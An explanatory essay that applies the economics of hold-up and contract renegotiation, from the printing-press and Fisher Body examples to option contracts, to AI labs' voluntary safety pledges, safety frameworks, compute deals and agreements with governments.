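# Hold-up and Renegotiation in Voluntary AI Safety Commitments and Compute Partnerships

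## What AI labs promise, and to whom

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made many promises about safety: to test new models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft, to let outsiders check the work, and in some cases to stop if the safeguards are not ready. Over the same years they have come to depend on other organisations for money, customers and above all compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. Some of those organisations can later ask for different terms.

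Renegotiation means changing an agreement, with the consent of its parties, before it ends. Hold-up is a narrower idea. It occurs when one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment that the contract does not protect and that is worth much more inside the relationship than outside it. Economists developed both ideas by studying ordinary business, such as a supplier that builds a factory to serve a single customer. How far they apply to a safety promise depends on the kind of promise and on whether there is another party to it.

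### The parties

Cloud providers own data centres and rent compute to labs. Of the three largest, Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, lists all three companies' cloud platforms as places where customers can get its models. All three also develop their own models, so one company can be a lab's supplier, shareholder, distributor and competitor at once.

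Governments buy AI services, regulate AI, and test models through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Private evaluators do similar testing, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. An evaluator usually needs the lab's permission to access an unreleased model, which limits how much it can demand of the lab.

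Staff know more than any outsider about whether a lab keeps its commitments, and they can resign or report a breach. Anthropic, for instance, runs an anonymous channel for employees who suspect a breach of its safety policy. The public bears much of the risk but has no agreement with the labs.

Four kinds of promise connect these parties.

| Kind of promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Who loses if it lapses |
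|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | As a rule, no one in court | Each company, for itself | The public, and any company that kept the pledge at a cost |
| Safety framework | The lab's own board and managers; a regulator where a statute applies | The lab | The public, and staff or customers who relied on it |
| Contract for compute | Either party, in court or arbitration | Both parties together | Whichever party has already invested |
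| Agreement with a government | Either party, if it is a purchase; in practice no one, if it is voluntary testing | Both parties, though the government may also change the law | The agency or the lab, and the public if testing stops |

### Public pledges

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments brokered by the Biden administration and listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses before major releases (red-teaming) and to involve outside experts in this testing. They also promised to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), share information about risks, and publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White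 House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The wording of the commitments is looser than a contract lawyer would want. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, which excludes GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues, but this is only a statement of present plans, and no clause covers how a company might amend its commitments or withdraw from them. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that the document left open who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The administration that brokered the commitments left office in January 2025, and the text names no body to take over its role.

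All of this was deliberate. The White House consistently called the commitments voluntary and described them as only a first step towards binding obligations. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected binding rules to take time and credited the pledge with "some measure of accountability" in the meantime.

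Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The British and South Korean governments secured the commitments, and the signatories included Chinese and Emirati firms as well as American ones. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

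The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), makes that last undertaking less strict than it sounds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The preamble also allows the companies' approaches, as set out in the numbered paragraphs, to evolve, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. The promise not to develop or deploy, the strongest in the document, is in one of those paragraphs, so a signatory may revise it on those terms.

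In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The record since then supports his caution. The Seoul text sets no penalty for failing to publish a safety framework, and in late 2025, months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed four of the original sixteen signatories as having published none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

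The newest pledge is an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with the Trump administration on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the legal position well enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the terms as "police yourselves".

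The accord originally had no dates, but the six companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance by the later date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. However, a standing government task force now meets the companies and can ask them in January what they did in December, which goes further than the 2023 text.

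*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The 2023 and 2024 pledges help meet the first condition, since the companies commit to publishing, but they do little for the second and nothing for the third. Rost calls the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design among the six arrangements in the study, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

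### A lab's own safety framework

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines such a framework as a developer's advance commitment to measures that apply once a model crosses a given capability threshold. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the lab adds security around the model's weights and monitors use more closely. Some frameworks include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or release when the required safeguards are not ready.

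The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) compares a dozen frameworks. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until safeguards meet a set standard. Meta promises not to release a model that reaches its "High" level and to stop development at its "Critical" level. Nvidia makes a much milder promise for its top tier, which requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee. The frameworks also differ in how often companies test their models and how much margin they leave before a threshold.

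Labs mostly enforce their own commitments. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists. They also cite research that found labs had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A lab can also rewrite its own framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4. Five of them belong to the series that began in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

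Labs can revise their commitments often in good faith, because the science advances and a threshold that made sense in 2023 may be useless now. But readers can't tell from the version numbers alone which changes across the nine versions corrected errors and which removed burdensome requirements.

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In response, Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. A regulator can enforce promises in the compliance framework, but not those made only in the voluntary policy.

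### Contracts for compute

Suppose a lab reserves a large block of chips for five years. The cloud provider has to put up buildings, order hardware and secure electricity long before the first payment is due, so it often wants take-or-pay terms, under which the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The lab plans its next models around a delivery date and adapts its software to the provider's chips.

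Either party to a compute contract can go to court or arbitration if the other defaults, and neither can change the price alone unless the contract allows it. If the deal collapses, the party that has sunk more into it loses more. That may be the provider, left with a half-empty data centre, or the lab, left without compute for a training run. A lab can reduce its potential losses by buying from several providers, and Anthropic describes its partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "deliberately diversified".

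AI labs' contracts with vendors can include safety terms as well as prices. Anthropic, for example, adds security terms to its contracts with vendors that host its data or infrastructure, including requirements for independent audits and recognised certifications. The 2023 White House pledge covers much the same subject, since the companies undertook to protect model weights from theft. But a lab that breaks the pledge faces criticism rather than the legal claim a customer could bring against a vendor for breach of contract.

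### Agreements with governments

Promises to governments are the most mixed category, because a government may deal with a lab as a buyer or as a tester. A defence ministry that buys access to a model signs a contract much like any other customer's, though public buyers often keep a right to cancel for their own convenience. A safety institute that wants to examine a model before release may have only a non-binding promise of access from the lab.

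The early British experience shows how weak such agreements can be. Around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models for testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK institute the access they had agreed to. The institute had no statutory power to require it. When such an agreement lapses, the lab loses very little, but the institute cannot examine the model and the public loses a safeguard it probably did not know about.

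Unlike any other counterparty, a government that dislikes the terms can legislate, investigate, or take its business elsewhere, even over matters unrelated to the original agreement. A voluntary promise to a government is therefore somewhat less voluntary than it looks, and the government can make demands of the lab that no cloud provider could.

### Why a pledge is not a contract

English and American courts enforce a promise as a contract when identifiable parties have agreed on definite terms, intended to be bound, and each given something in exchange (consideration). Many other legal systems do not require consideration but still require an intention to be bound. The White House and Seoul commitments meet almost none of these requirements. The companies labelled them voluntary, the governments gave nothing definite in return, and the people they concern took no part in making them.

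Calculating damages is a further obstacle. A court normally awards the injured party the money that performance would have been worth to it. A cloud customer can estimate that amount when chips never arrive, but it is hard to estimate for a safety test that a lab skipped, at least until something goes wrong. By then, the harm may fall on people with no link to the lab.

Some legal routes exist without a contract. A person who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result can sometimes recover compensation. An employee who turned down another job because of a specific assurance might try this. Consumer regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for misleading public statements, and investors can sue over false ones. These routes work best against a lab that secretly ignores a policy it claims to follow, and far less well against one that announces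 its policy has changed.

Changing a contract requires the consent of the other party, who can refuse or demand something in return, but a lab can change its own pledge without anyone's consent. Such a change is a unilateral revision rather than a renegotiation, and it isn't hold-up because no counterparty has extracted anything. Hold-up can still lead to unilateral revision. A lab under pressure from an investor, a supplier or a government customer may find a promise to the public the easiest thing to give up, since the public can't demand anything in return for releasing the lab from it.

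Contracts do not always outlast pledges. No contract covers every case, and a party with little to lose from a breakdown can often get the other side to sign new terms, which no court will then undo. A pledge with no legal force may survive for years if a lab would lose its best researchers or its customers' trust by breaking it. Bargaining power also shifts after a promise is made, for example when a lab needs far more compute than it planned for, a provider has built capacity for one tenant, or a ministry has come to rely on a model it cannot easily replace. Which of these promises last once one side has gained leverage?

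## How a sunk investment gives the other side bargaining power

A party often gains leverage from money the other side has already spent. A lab can compare several offers before it signs with a cloud provider. Once it has rewritten its software for one provider's chips, leaving would waste much of that work. The provider knows this and can use it to bargain for better terms.

### Quasi-rents and the printing press

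Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the problem with the example of a printing press. An owner installs a press for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase price works out to $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. After installation, the purchase price is a sunk cost. A second publisher could use the press where it stands but would pay at most $3,500 a day.

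The quasi-rent is the value of a sunk investment inside a relationship minus its value in the best alternative use. Here it is $2,000 a day, the difference between the two publishers' payments. Klein and colleagues call this the appropriable part of a $3,000 quasi-rent, which they measure against moving the press elsewhere. If the first publisher claims financial trouble and offers $4,000 a day, the owner can no longer recover the cost of the press but still earns more by accepting than by switching to the second publisher.

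The press owner has leverage too. A newspaper with no other press available can't wait a month for a replacement, so the owner might pretend the press has broken down and ask for more than $5,500. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein 1988) later treated "hold-up" and the appropriation of quasi-rents as the same idea.

Hold-up differs from ordinary monopoly. Dozens of press owners may have competed for the original contract, and the market power appears only after one of them has installed a machine. Oliver Williamson, another founder of this literature, called the problem "ex post small numbers opportunism", in which a party that had many possible partners before the deal has very few after it. A lab that pays a high price because chips are scarce when it signs has not been held up.

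Even an enforceable contract gives only partial protection, because courts are slow. If a press owner threatens to remove the machine illegally, the publisher can seek an injunction, but it loses readers while it waits. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which had cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had still not decided the cases, and the customers that settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts entitled them to.

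### A lab adapts its software

Suppose a lab can spend $70 million to adapt its software to one provider's chips. The adapted software is worth $100 million if the two work together and $20 million if the lab takes it elsewhere, in which case the provider gets nothing. No contract fixes how they will divide the $100 million, so they bargain after the lab has spent its money, and they split the gain from reaching a deal equally.

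| | Worth 20 elsewhere | Worth 50 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Value with this provider | 100 | 100 |
| Gain from reaching a deal | 80 | 50 |
| Lab receives | 20 + 40 = 60 | 50 + 25 = 75 |
| Provider receives | 40 | 25 |
| Lab's profit after spending 70 | −10 | 5 |

The cost of 70 does not affect the bargaining, because the lab has already spent it. A lab that foresees a payment of 60 will not invest, even though investing would give the two parties a combined net gain of 30. If the software would be worth 50 elsewhere, the lab receives 75 and invests. The lab breaks even if the software would be worth 40 elsewhere.

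In the left-hand column, the lab anticipates the bargaining and does not invest, so nobody writes the software and an observer sees no demand or dispute. Hold-up becomes visible when a party invests anyway, because it trusted its partner or did not expect conditions to change as they did.

An obvious remedy is for the provider to share the cost. If it paid 20 of the 70, the lab would spend 50 and receive 60, and both would come out ahead. This works for things a court can check, such as an equipment purchase, but less well for engineers' effort, since a lab could take the money and do the job badly. The formal theory concentrates on investments like engineers' effort, which a contract cannot describe or a court cannot verify.

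### How much a party invests

Labs usually choose how much to invest as well as whether to invest. Let *i* be the lab's spending, *v(i)* the value of the result inside the relationship, and *r(i)* its value outside. The parties' joint gain is *v(i) − i*. With diminishing returns, it is greatest when one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of value:

v′(i) = 1

The lab, however, receives *r(i) + ½[v(i) − r(i)]*, which simplifies to *½[v(i) + r(i)]*, and bears the whole cost. It stops spending when

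½[v′(i) + r′(i)] = 1

If extra spending adds less value outside the relationship than inside it, the lab spends too little. Suppose *v(i)* is 20 times the square root of *i*. The best level of spending is then 100, which yields a joint gain of 100. If the work is worthless elsewhere, the lab spends only 25 and the joint gain falls to 75. If the work is half as valuable elsewhere, the lab spends about 56, for a joint gain of about 94.

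Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, derive the same pair of conditions in more general notation. In their model the parties always reach a deal, because renegotiation costs nothing and both know all the relevant facts. Oddly, as Grossman and Hart point out, the investor still gives half its attention to what would happen without a deal.

The incentive to invest depends on *r′*, the amount that extra spending adds to the outside value. A backup contract worth the same whether or not the lab adapts its software would help the lab in bargaining but give it no extra reason to adapt the software. The lab would have more reason to do so if the adapted software ran on several kinds of chip.

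A party may also invest too much, purely to bargain better, if spending adds more to the outside value than to the inside value. Klein and colleagues gave the example of a publisher that maintains standby presses it would not otherwise want. A lab that keeps its software running on three providers' chips may be doing something similar, although it also gains protection against breakdowns and shortages.

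### What ownership changes

Grossman and Hart divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover everything the contract leaves open and belong to the asset's owner. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer and then wants another print run. If the contract has no clause on further runs, whoever owns the press decides. Likewise, if a compute contract has no clause on which customers come first during a shortage, the owner of the data centre can choose.

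In this theory, ownership improves a party's bargaining position only by raising what it would get if talks failed. A lab that owned the data centre could keep using its adapted software if talks with the company that runs it failed. If ownership raised the outside value in the worked example from 20 to 80, the lab would receive 90 and would be willing to spend its 70.

Earlier writers tended to treat a merger as a cure for hold-up. Grossman and Hart showed that a merger protects one party's investment at the expense of the other's, so control should go to the party whose investment matters more. If a lab took over its compute provider, the provider would have less control and less reason to spend its own money on improvements that suit the lab.

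*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the argument to employees and reduces ownership to a single right, the right to exclude others from an asset. In its example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one wealthy customer, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and so does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains with the customer alone, expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

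Who owns an asset therefore matters even to people who will never own it. The example also shows why assets that are useless apart should have one owner. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, everyone else would need the consent of both to use the boat. A data centre and its only power supply are in much the same position.

Hart and Moore separate control over an asset from a claim on its profits. An investor with a large financial stake in a lab may have no say over what the lab does with its models, while a supplier with no shares may be able to switch off the machines. Leverage over a lab therefore depends on voting rights, vetoes and termination clauses as well as equity stakes.

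### When the demand is not for money

The theory of hold-up covers any decision that the contract leaves open, not just price, which was the issue in the printing press example. Grossman and Hart describe a power station beside a coal mine, where the parties can't list in advance every impurity that might harm the boiler. Suppose ash turns out to be the problem. If the station owns the mine, it can order coal from a cleaner seam. If the mine owns the station instead, it can order changes to the boiler.

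A cloud provider could similarly ask a lab for an earlier release or looser usage rules. Suppose the lab in the earlier example spent 70 on software worth 20 elsewhere because the provider had informally promised terms that would leave it with 85. If the provider then reopens the terms, equal bargaining would leave the lab with 60. The provider can take the difference of 25 as a higher price, or offer to forgo the increase if the lab releases its next model before safety testing is complete.

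Suppose early release is worth 25 to the provider, and the lab would lose 10 in reputation and staff goodwill. The lab would rather skip the tests than pay the higher price, and the provider loses nothing by agreeing. The deal suits both, but it leaves out the people an undertested model might harm. Grossman and Hart's result that renegotiation ends efficiently applies only to the two parties negotiating. If the lab would lose more than 25 by skipping the tests, because a law required them or its best researchers would resign, it would pay the higher price and keep the tests.

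Hold-up can also weaken safety even if the other side never makes a demand. A lab might decide not to build strong protection for its model weights around one provider's hardware if it expected the provider to take advantage of that dependence later.

### A four-part test

Four conditions together identify hold-up in a particular case:

1. One party has made an investment that it cannot recover and that is worth much more with this partner than with any other.
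2. The contract leaves a gap: it does not settle the disputed matter in a form that a court could enforce in time to help.
3. The other party makes a new demand after the investment, beyond what the two had understood when they agreed.
4. Leaving the relationship would be costly for the party that faces the demand.

Exit can become cheap even after a lab has made a specific investment, for example if a rival provider starts to offer chips compatible with the software the lab has adapted. The demand must also be new. Klein and colleagues define opportunism as a failure to perform that the other party did not anticipate, and they accept that Westinghouse's cancellation was not opportunistic if the company and its customers had always understood who would bear the risk of a jump in uranium prices.

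The test separates hold-up from three other reasons a lab might weaken a promise. One is a race, in which a lab cuts its testing because a rival is about to release a better model. The rival has demanded nothing and would probably prefer that the lab take longer. A better contract with the cloud provider would not help, because the pressure comes from a company with which the lab has no agreement.

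Time inconsistency means that a plan that looked best to a party when it was made no longer looks best to that party when it is time to act. A lab might sincerely promise to pause at a certain capability level, then find the pause far more expensive once it has a finished model and customers waiting. The lab may have sunk a lot of money by then, but no partner has used that to extract anything from it.

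Moral hazard arises when one party is harmed by another's actions but can't observe them, as when a lab quietly runs only half the tests it promised. In Grossman and Hart's model, by contrast, both parties can see everything that matters but have difficulty proving it to a court. Audits are a natural remedy for hidden conduct, but they do little against a partner's open demands.

Real cases can combine these causes. If switching providers would take a lab six months, the delay hurts the lab more when rivals are close behind, so a race can strengthen the provider's bargaining position. Calling the result hold-up would still require evidence that the provider made a demand. That evidence is hard to find because companies negotiate in private and both sides usually describe the new terms as a success.

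### Fisher Body and General Motors

The best-known example of hold-up, the Fisher Body case, shows how hard hold-up can be to diagnose. *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* (Langlois, 2018) calls it an "omnipresent meme" in the field. In 1919 General Motors (GM) signed a ten-year contract under which Fisher Body would supply substantially all of its closed car bodies. The price was cost plus 17.6 per cent, where cost did not include the cost of capital. GM also bought 60 per cent of Fisher's shares, and in 1926 it bought the rest.

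According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher had to invest in equipment for GM's models, and the exclusive contract protected Fisher but exposed GM. Demand for closed cars then rose far beyond expectations. GM thought the price formula had become too generous, and Fisher refused to build plants next to GM's assembly lines. GM found the relationship "intolerable" and bought Fisher.

Coase (2000) reviewed the records in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* and concluded that "there is no evidence that a holdup occurred." Fisher had built plants beside GM's in Pontiac, St Louis, Lansing, Buffalo and elsewhere. Alfred Sloan, GM's president, later testified that Fisher had been unwilling to invest in such plants, but Coase thought Sloan was describing a disagreement over who should put up the capital. Three of the Fisher brothers also sat on GM's board by 1924, which made them unlikely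 to swindle the company.

Two other papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics* reached similar conclusions. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the two companies' dealings before the merger "exhibited trust rather than opportunism". Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argued that GM mainly wanted to keep the Fisher brothers and solve the problem of financing new plants. The brothers' employment contracts expired in October 1924, as did the voting trust that had stopped GM from using its majority. Freeland argued that GM could then have outvoted Fisher and ended any attempt at hold-up.

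In *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) agreed that the contract had worked well until 1924 and narrowed the hold-up claim to 1925 and 1926, when Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies beside the Buick factory in Flint, Michigan. Fisher kept making them in Detroit, 57 miles away, and charged its 17.6 per cent markup on the extra labour and transport costs. Klein interprets this as pressure for a large payment, which GM eventually made by buying the remaining Fisher shares.

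All sides now accept that the companies disagreed about Flint. Under the four-part test, the specific investments and the gap in the contract are fairly clear. GM had built its production around one supplier, and the contract did not say where each new plant should go. The demand is much less certain. Klein infers it from Fisher's conduct, and he concedes that a Flint plant, with only three or four years of the contract left, would have exposed Fisher to hold-up by GM. Fisher would therefore have refused to build there whether it was trying to extract money or protect itself.

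It is also doubtful that the cost of leaving weakened GM's position. GM could not easily buy its bodies elsewhere before 1929, but as majority shareholder it could overrule Fisher Body without leaving. Its votes could not make the Fisher brothers stay, however, and Freeland reports that the brothers held up GM as employees after the merger. On this evidence, Fisher Body is weak support for the claim that hold-up drives mergers. It is still a fair example of how one refusal can fit two opposite explanations, a problem that also arises when a lab and its compute provider disagree about new capacity.

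Organizations and Markets' *GM-Fisher* (2008) reports the legal scholar Victor Goldberg's argument that the 1919 contract was never legally enforceable. Klein replied that this made no economic difference, because both companies believed the contract was binding and behaved accordingly. If Klein is right, people can invest in reliance on a voluntary promise that no court would uphold, and lose their investment when the promise changes.

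### Could a better contract remove the problem?

Coase doubted that specific investments usually cause serious trouble. Business people told him in 1932 that a customer could buy the special equipment, even when it stood in a supplier's factory. He also cited A. O. Smith, a car-frame maker that depended heavily on GM and worked with it harmoniously for decades without a merger.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a more radical objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). The theory of hold-up assumes that the parties can't describe the future well enough to write a complete contract. It also assumes that they can predict their payoffs, since they hold back investment only because they foresee the later bargaining. Maskin and Tirole argued that parties who can predict their payoffs don't need to describe the future in advance, because they can agree on rules that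 induce both sides to describe it truthfully once it arrives.

Such rules might work as follows. Suppose the software a lab has adapted is worth either a lot or a little to the provider, and both can see which, but a court cannot. The contract sets a high price if the provider reports a high value and a low price otherwise. Because this tempts the provider to report a low value, the contract lets the lab challenge a low report. A challenged provider must pay a large fine, and may then buy the software at an in-between price that is worth paying only if the true value is high. If the provider buys, this shows its report was false, and the lab receives the fine. If it declines, the lab also pays a fine, and both fines go to an outsider. The lab therefore has reason to challenge only false reports, and the provider has no reason to make one. The price then follows the true value, so the lab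 can invest with confidence.

Grossman and Hart had partly anticipated the objection. They imagined a future with many possible situations, each calling for a different service. A manager may have a good idea of what a typical service will be worth but be unable to afford a contract that describes every one. This explains why the parties leave the descriptions out, but Maskin and Tirole designed their rules to work without them.

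Oliver Hart and John Moore gave a different reply in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999). The rules depend on threats that would hurt both parties, such as fines paid to an outsider. If a threat had to be carried out, both parties would do better to cancel the contract and share the money. Since they can't bind themselves never to renegotiate, each can see that the threat isn't credible. The rules also require a lot of knowledge, since a small doubt about what the other party has seen can make an honest report risky and a false challenge attractive.

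Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1995 that a simple option contract can restore the incentive to invest. The seller chooses whether to deliver a fixed quantity, and the buyer's payment depends on that choice. A court only has to verify whether the seller delivered. This is realistic for a shipment of chips but much less so for a promise to test a model thoroughly, because the parties may disagree about what fulfills the promise. Labs and providers can therefore probably protect much of their spending on hardware by contract, but decisions about testing, release dates and permitted uses remain easier to reopen.

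## When contracts are rewritten, and who loses

Many changes to a contract do no harm. Suppose a lab has reserved chips for March, its new model will not be ready until June, and another customer would pay the cloud provider extra for the spring. Moving the lab's reservation to June leaves both parties better off than the original contract would.

Other renegotiations happen because one side has leverage. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), a company had hired fishermen in San Francisco for the Alaskan salmon season. Once in Alaska, the men refused to work unless the company raised their fixed pay from $50 or $60 to $100. The company could not find another crew in time, so its superintendent agreed. A US appeals court later refused to enforce the new terms, because the men had promised nothing beyond the work they already owed. Courts can still strike down changes that one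 party accepted under duress, but a company that needs to keep its supplier rarely sues.

A unilateral revision, such as a lab's rewrite of its own safety framework, involves no bargaining at all.

A renegotiation is forced, rather than mutually beneficial, when one party accepts terms that leave it worse off than if the old contract had been performed. The press owner who accepts $4,000 a day instead of $5,500 is better off than if the publisher had walked away, but worse off than if the publisher had kept its word. Microsoft and OpenAI have amended their agreement more than once, but whether either company was comparing the new terms with performance of the old contract or with the other walking away can't be inferred from their signatures alone.

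### Why a ban on renegotiation rarely holds

Parties who foresee a harmful renegotiation might forbid it in the original contract, but the ban is itself a term that they can drop by mutual consent. As the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1919, "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." A court will enforce the ban if one party objects to a change, but nobody will bring the case to court if both parties want it.

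Parties who can't foresee every case might include a procedure in their contract for revising the price later. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) shows that only a narrow range of these procedures will work, because the parties can also cancel the contract and sign a new one.

Parties to a contract can have reason to rule out a later change, even one that both would favour when the time came. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, illustrate this with a teacher who announces a Tuesday test so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and everyone would be happier to cancel the test. But if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they won't study.

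Their model of lending is closer to a lab's position. Suppose a bad project needs a dollar now and another dollar later, and eventually pays back $1.50. The lender would prefer not to fund it at all, but after spending the first dollar, it can get $1.50 back by lending a second, so it does. Entrepreneurs with bad projects know this and apply for loans. A lender with no money left for a second loan is in a stronger position, because the entrepreneur must find a new lender who knows less about the project, which makes refinancing less likely.

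Suppose a cloud provider agrees to hold back the last block of a lab's compute until the lab has finished its safety tests, and the lab misses the deadline. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the provider loses money by holding them back, so both parties prefer to waive the condition. A lab that expects the waiver has less reason to start testing early. If compute is scarce and other customers are waiting for the same chips, the provider loses little by refusing, so the condition may be more credible, at least while the provider itself wants the tests done.

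A contract is weaker still when its purpose is to influence someone outside it. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) models a company that promises its workers high severance pay. The promise makes cutting jobs expensive, so a rival considering the market expects the company to keep output high and may stay away. If the rival enters anyway, the company and its workers both gain by scrapping the severance terms and cutting output. When the company and its workers have the same information, the rival can predict this, and the contract does not deter it. A safety clause that a lab and its provider sign to reassure the public has the same weakness.

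Dewatripont found one exception, which can arise when the company or its workers have private information. Each may distrust the other's reasons for proposing a change, and the old terms can survive because the parties fail to agree on new ones. Such distrust is an awkward basis for a safety promise, since it depends on the parties knowing less about each other.

Physical rigidity can also help. Dewatripont and Maskin note that if a decision in one period can't be altered in the next, the parties have nothing to renegotiate. But then they also can't respond to what they learn later.

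The parties could instead agree to pay a large sum to an outsider if they ever change the contract. Dewatripont and Maskin object that the parties can bribe the outsider to waive the payment. The outsider receives nothing if the contract stays in force, so even a small bribe is attractive. The scheme therefore needs an outsider who can't be bribed, and Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a market might develop for third parties with a reputation for integrity. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Contracting with Third Parties*, are more optimistic that a third party can help with hold-up, partly because a fine only transfers money, which leaves no waste for the parties to avoid by renegotiating.

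### Option contracts and fixed quantities

A contract that the parties can rewrite is still useful because it determines what each gets if they fail to agree on new terms. Well-chosen original terms can therefore protect an investment even when the parties expect to change them.

The option contract in Nöldeke and Schmidt's *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (1995) protects investments like the one in this example. Suppose a block of compute is worth 100 to a lab. Delivering it costs the provider 60, or only 20 if the provider first spends 25 on cooling designed for this lab. The cooling would raise the parties' joint gain from 40 to 55. Without a contract, they split the gain from trade equally after the provider has spent its money. The provider ends up with 20 without the cooling and 40 − 25 = 15 with it, so it doesn't install the cooling.

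An option contract might let the provider either deliver and collect 90 or keep the compute and collect nothing. The provider then earns 90 − 60 = 30 without the cooling and 90 − 20 − 25 = 45 with it. It keeps the whole saving, so it invests. If it also pays the lab 15 at signing, it ends up with 30 and the lab with 25, compared with 20 each without a contract.

Neither party can gain by reopening this deal. The provider can't credibly threaten to withhold the compute, because delivery costs it 20 and brings in 90. The lab can't refuse to pay, because it owes the money on delivery.

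Hart and Moore assumed in 1988 that courts could not enforce a given level of trade, and found that investment suffered when both parties had to invest. Nöldeke and Schmidt instead rely on courts to verify delivery. Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, points out that they also assume that if one party's choice under the contract would be wasteful, the other party captures the whole gain from bargaining to avoid the waste. Economists have no agreed theory of how real parties bargain.

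The investment must also benefit the investor directly, as the cooling does by lowering the provider's own costs. If it instead made the compute more valuable to the lab, the provider would receive none of that extra value at a fixed price of 90. Schmitz calls this a cooperative investment and reports a result by Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch. If the parties share the gains from renegotiation, no contract can make a party invest efficiently in something that benefits only its partner, and signing one is no better than having none. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* gives a more general condition, under which option contracts work if investing improves the investor's fallback by enough to outweigh what the other side can take in bargaining.

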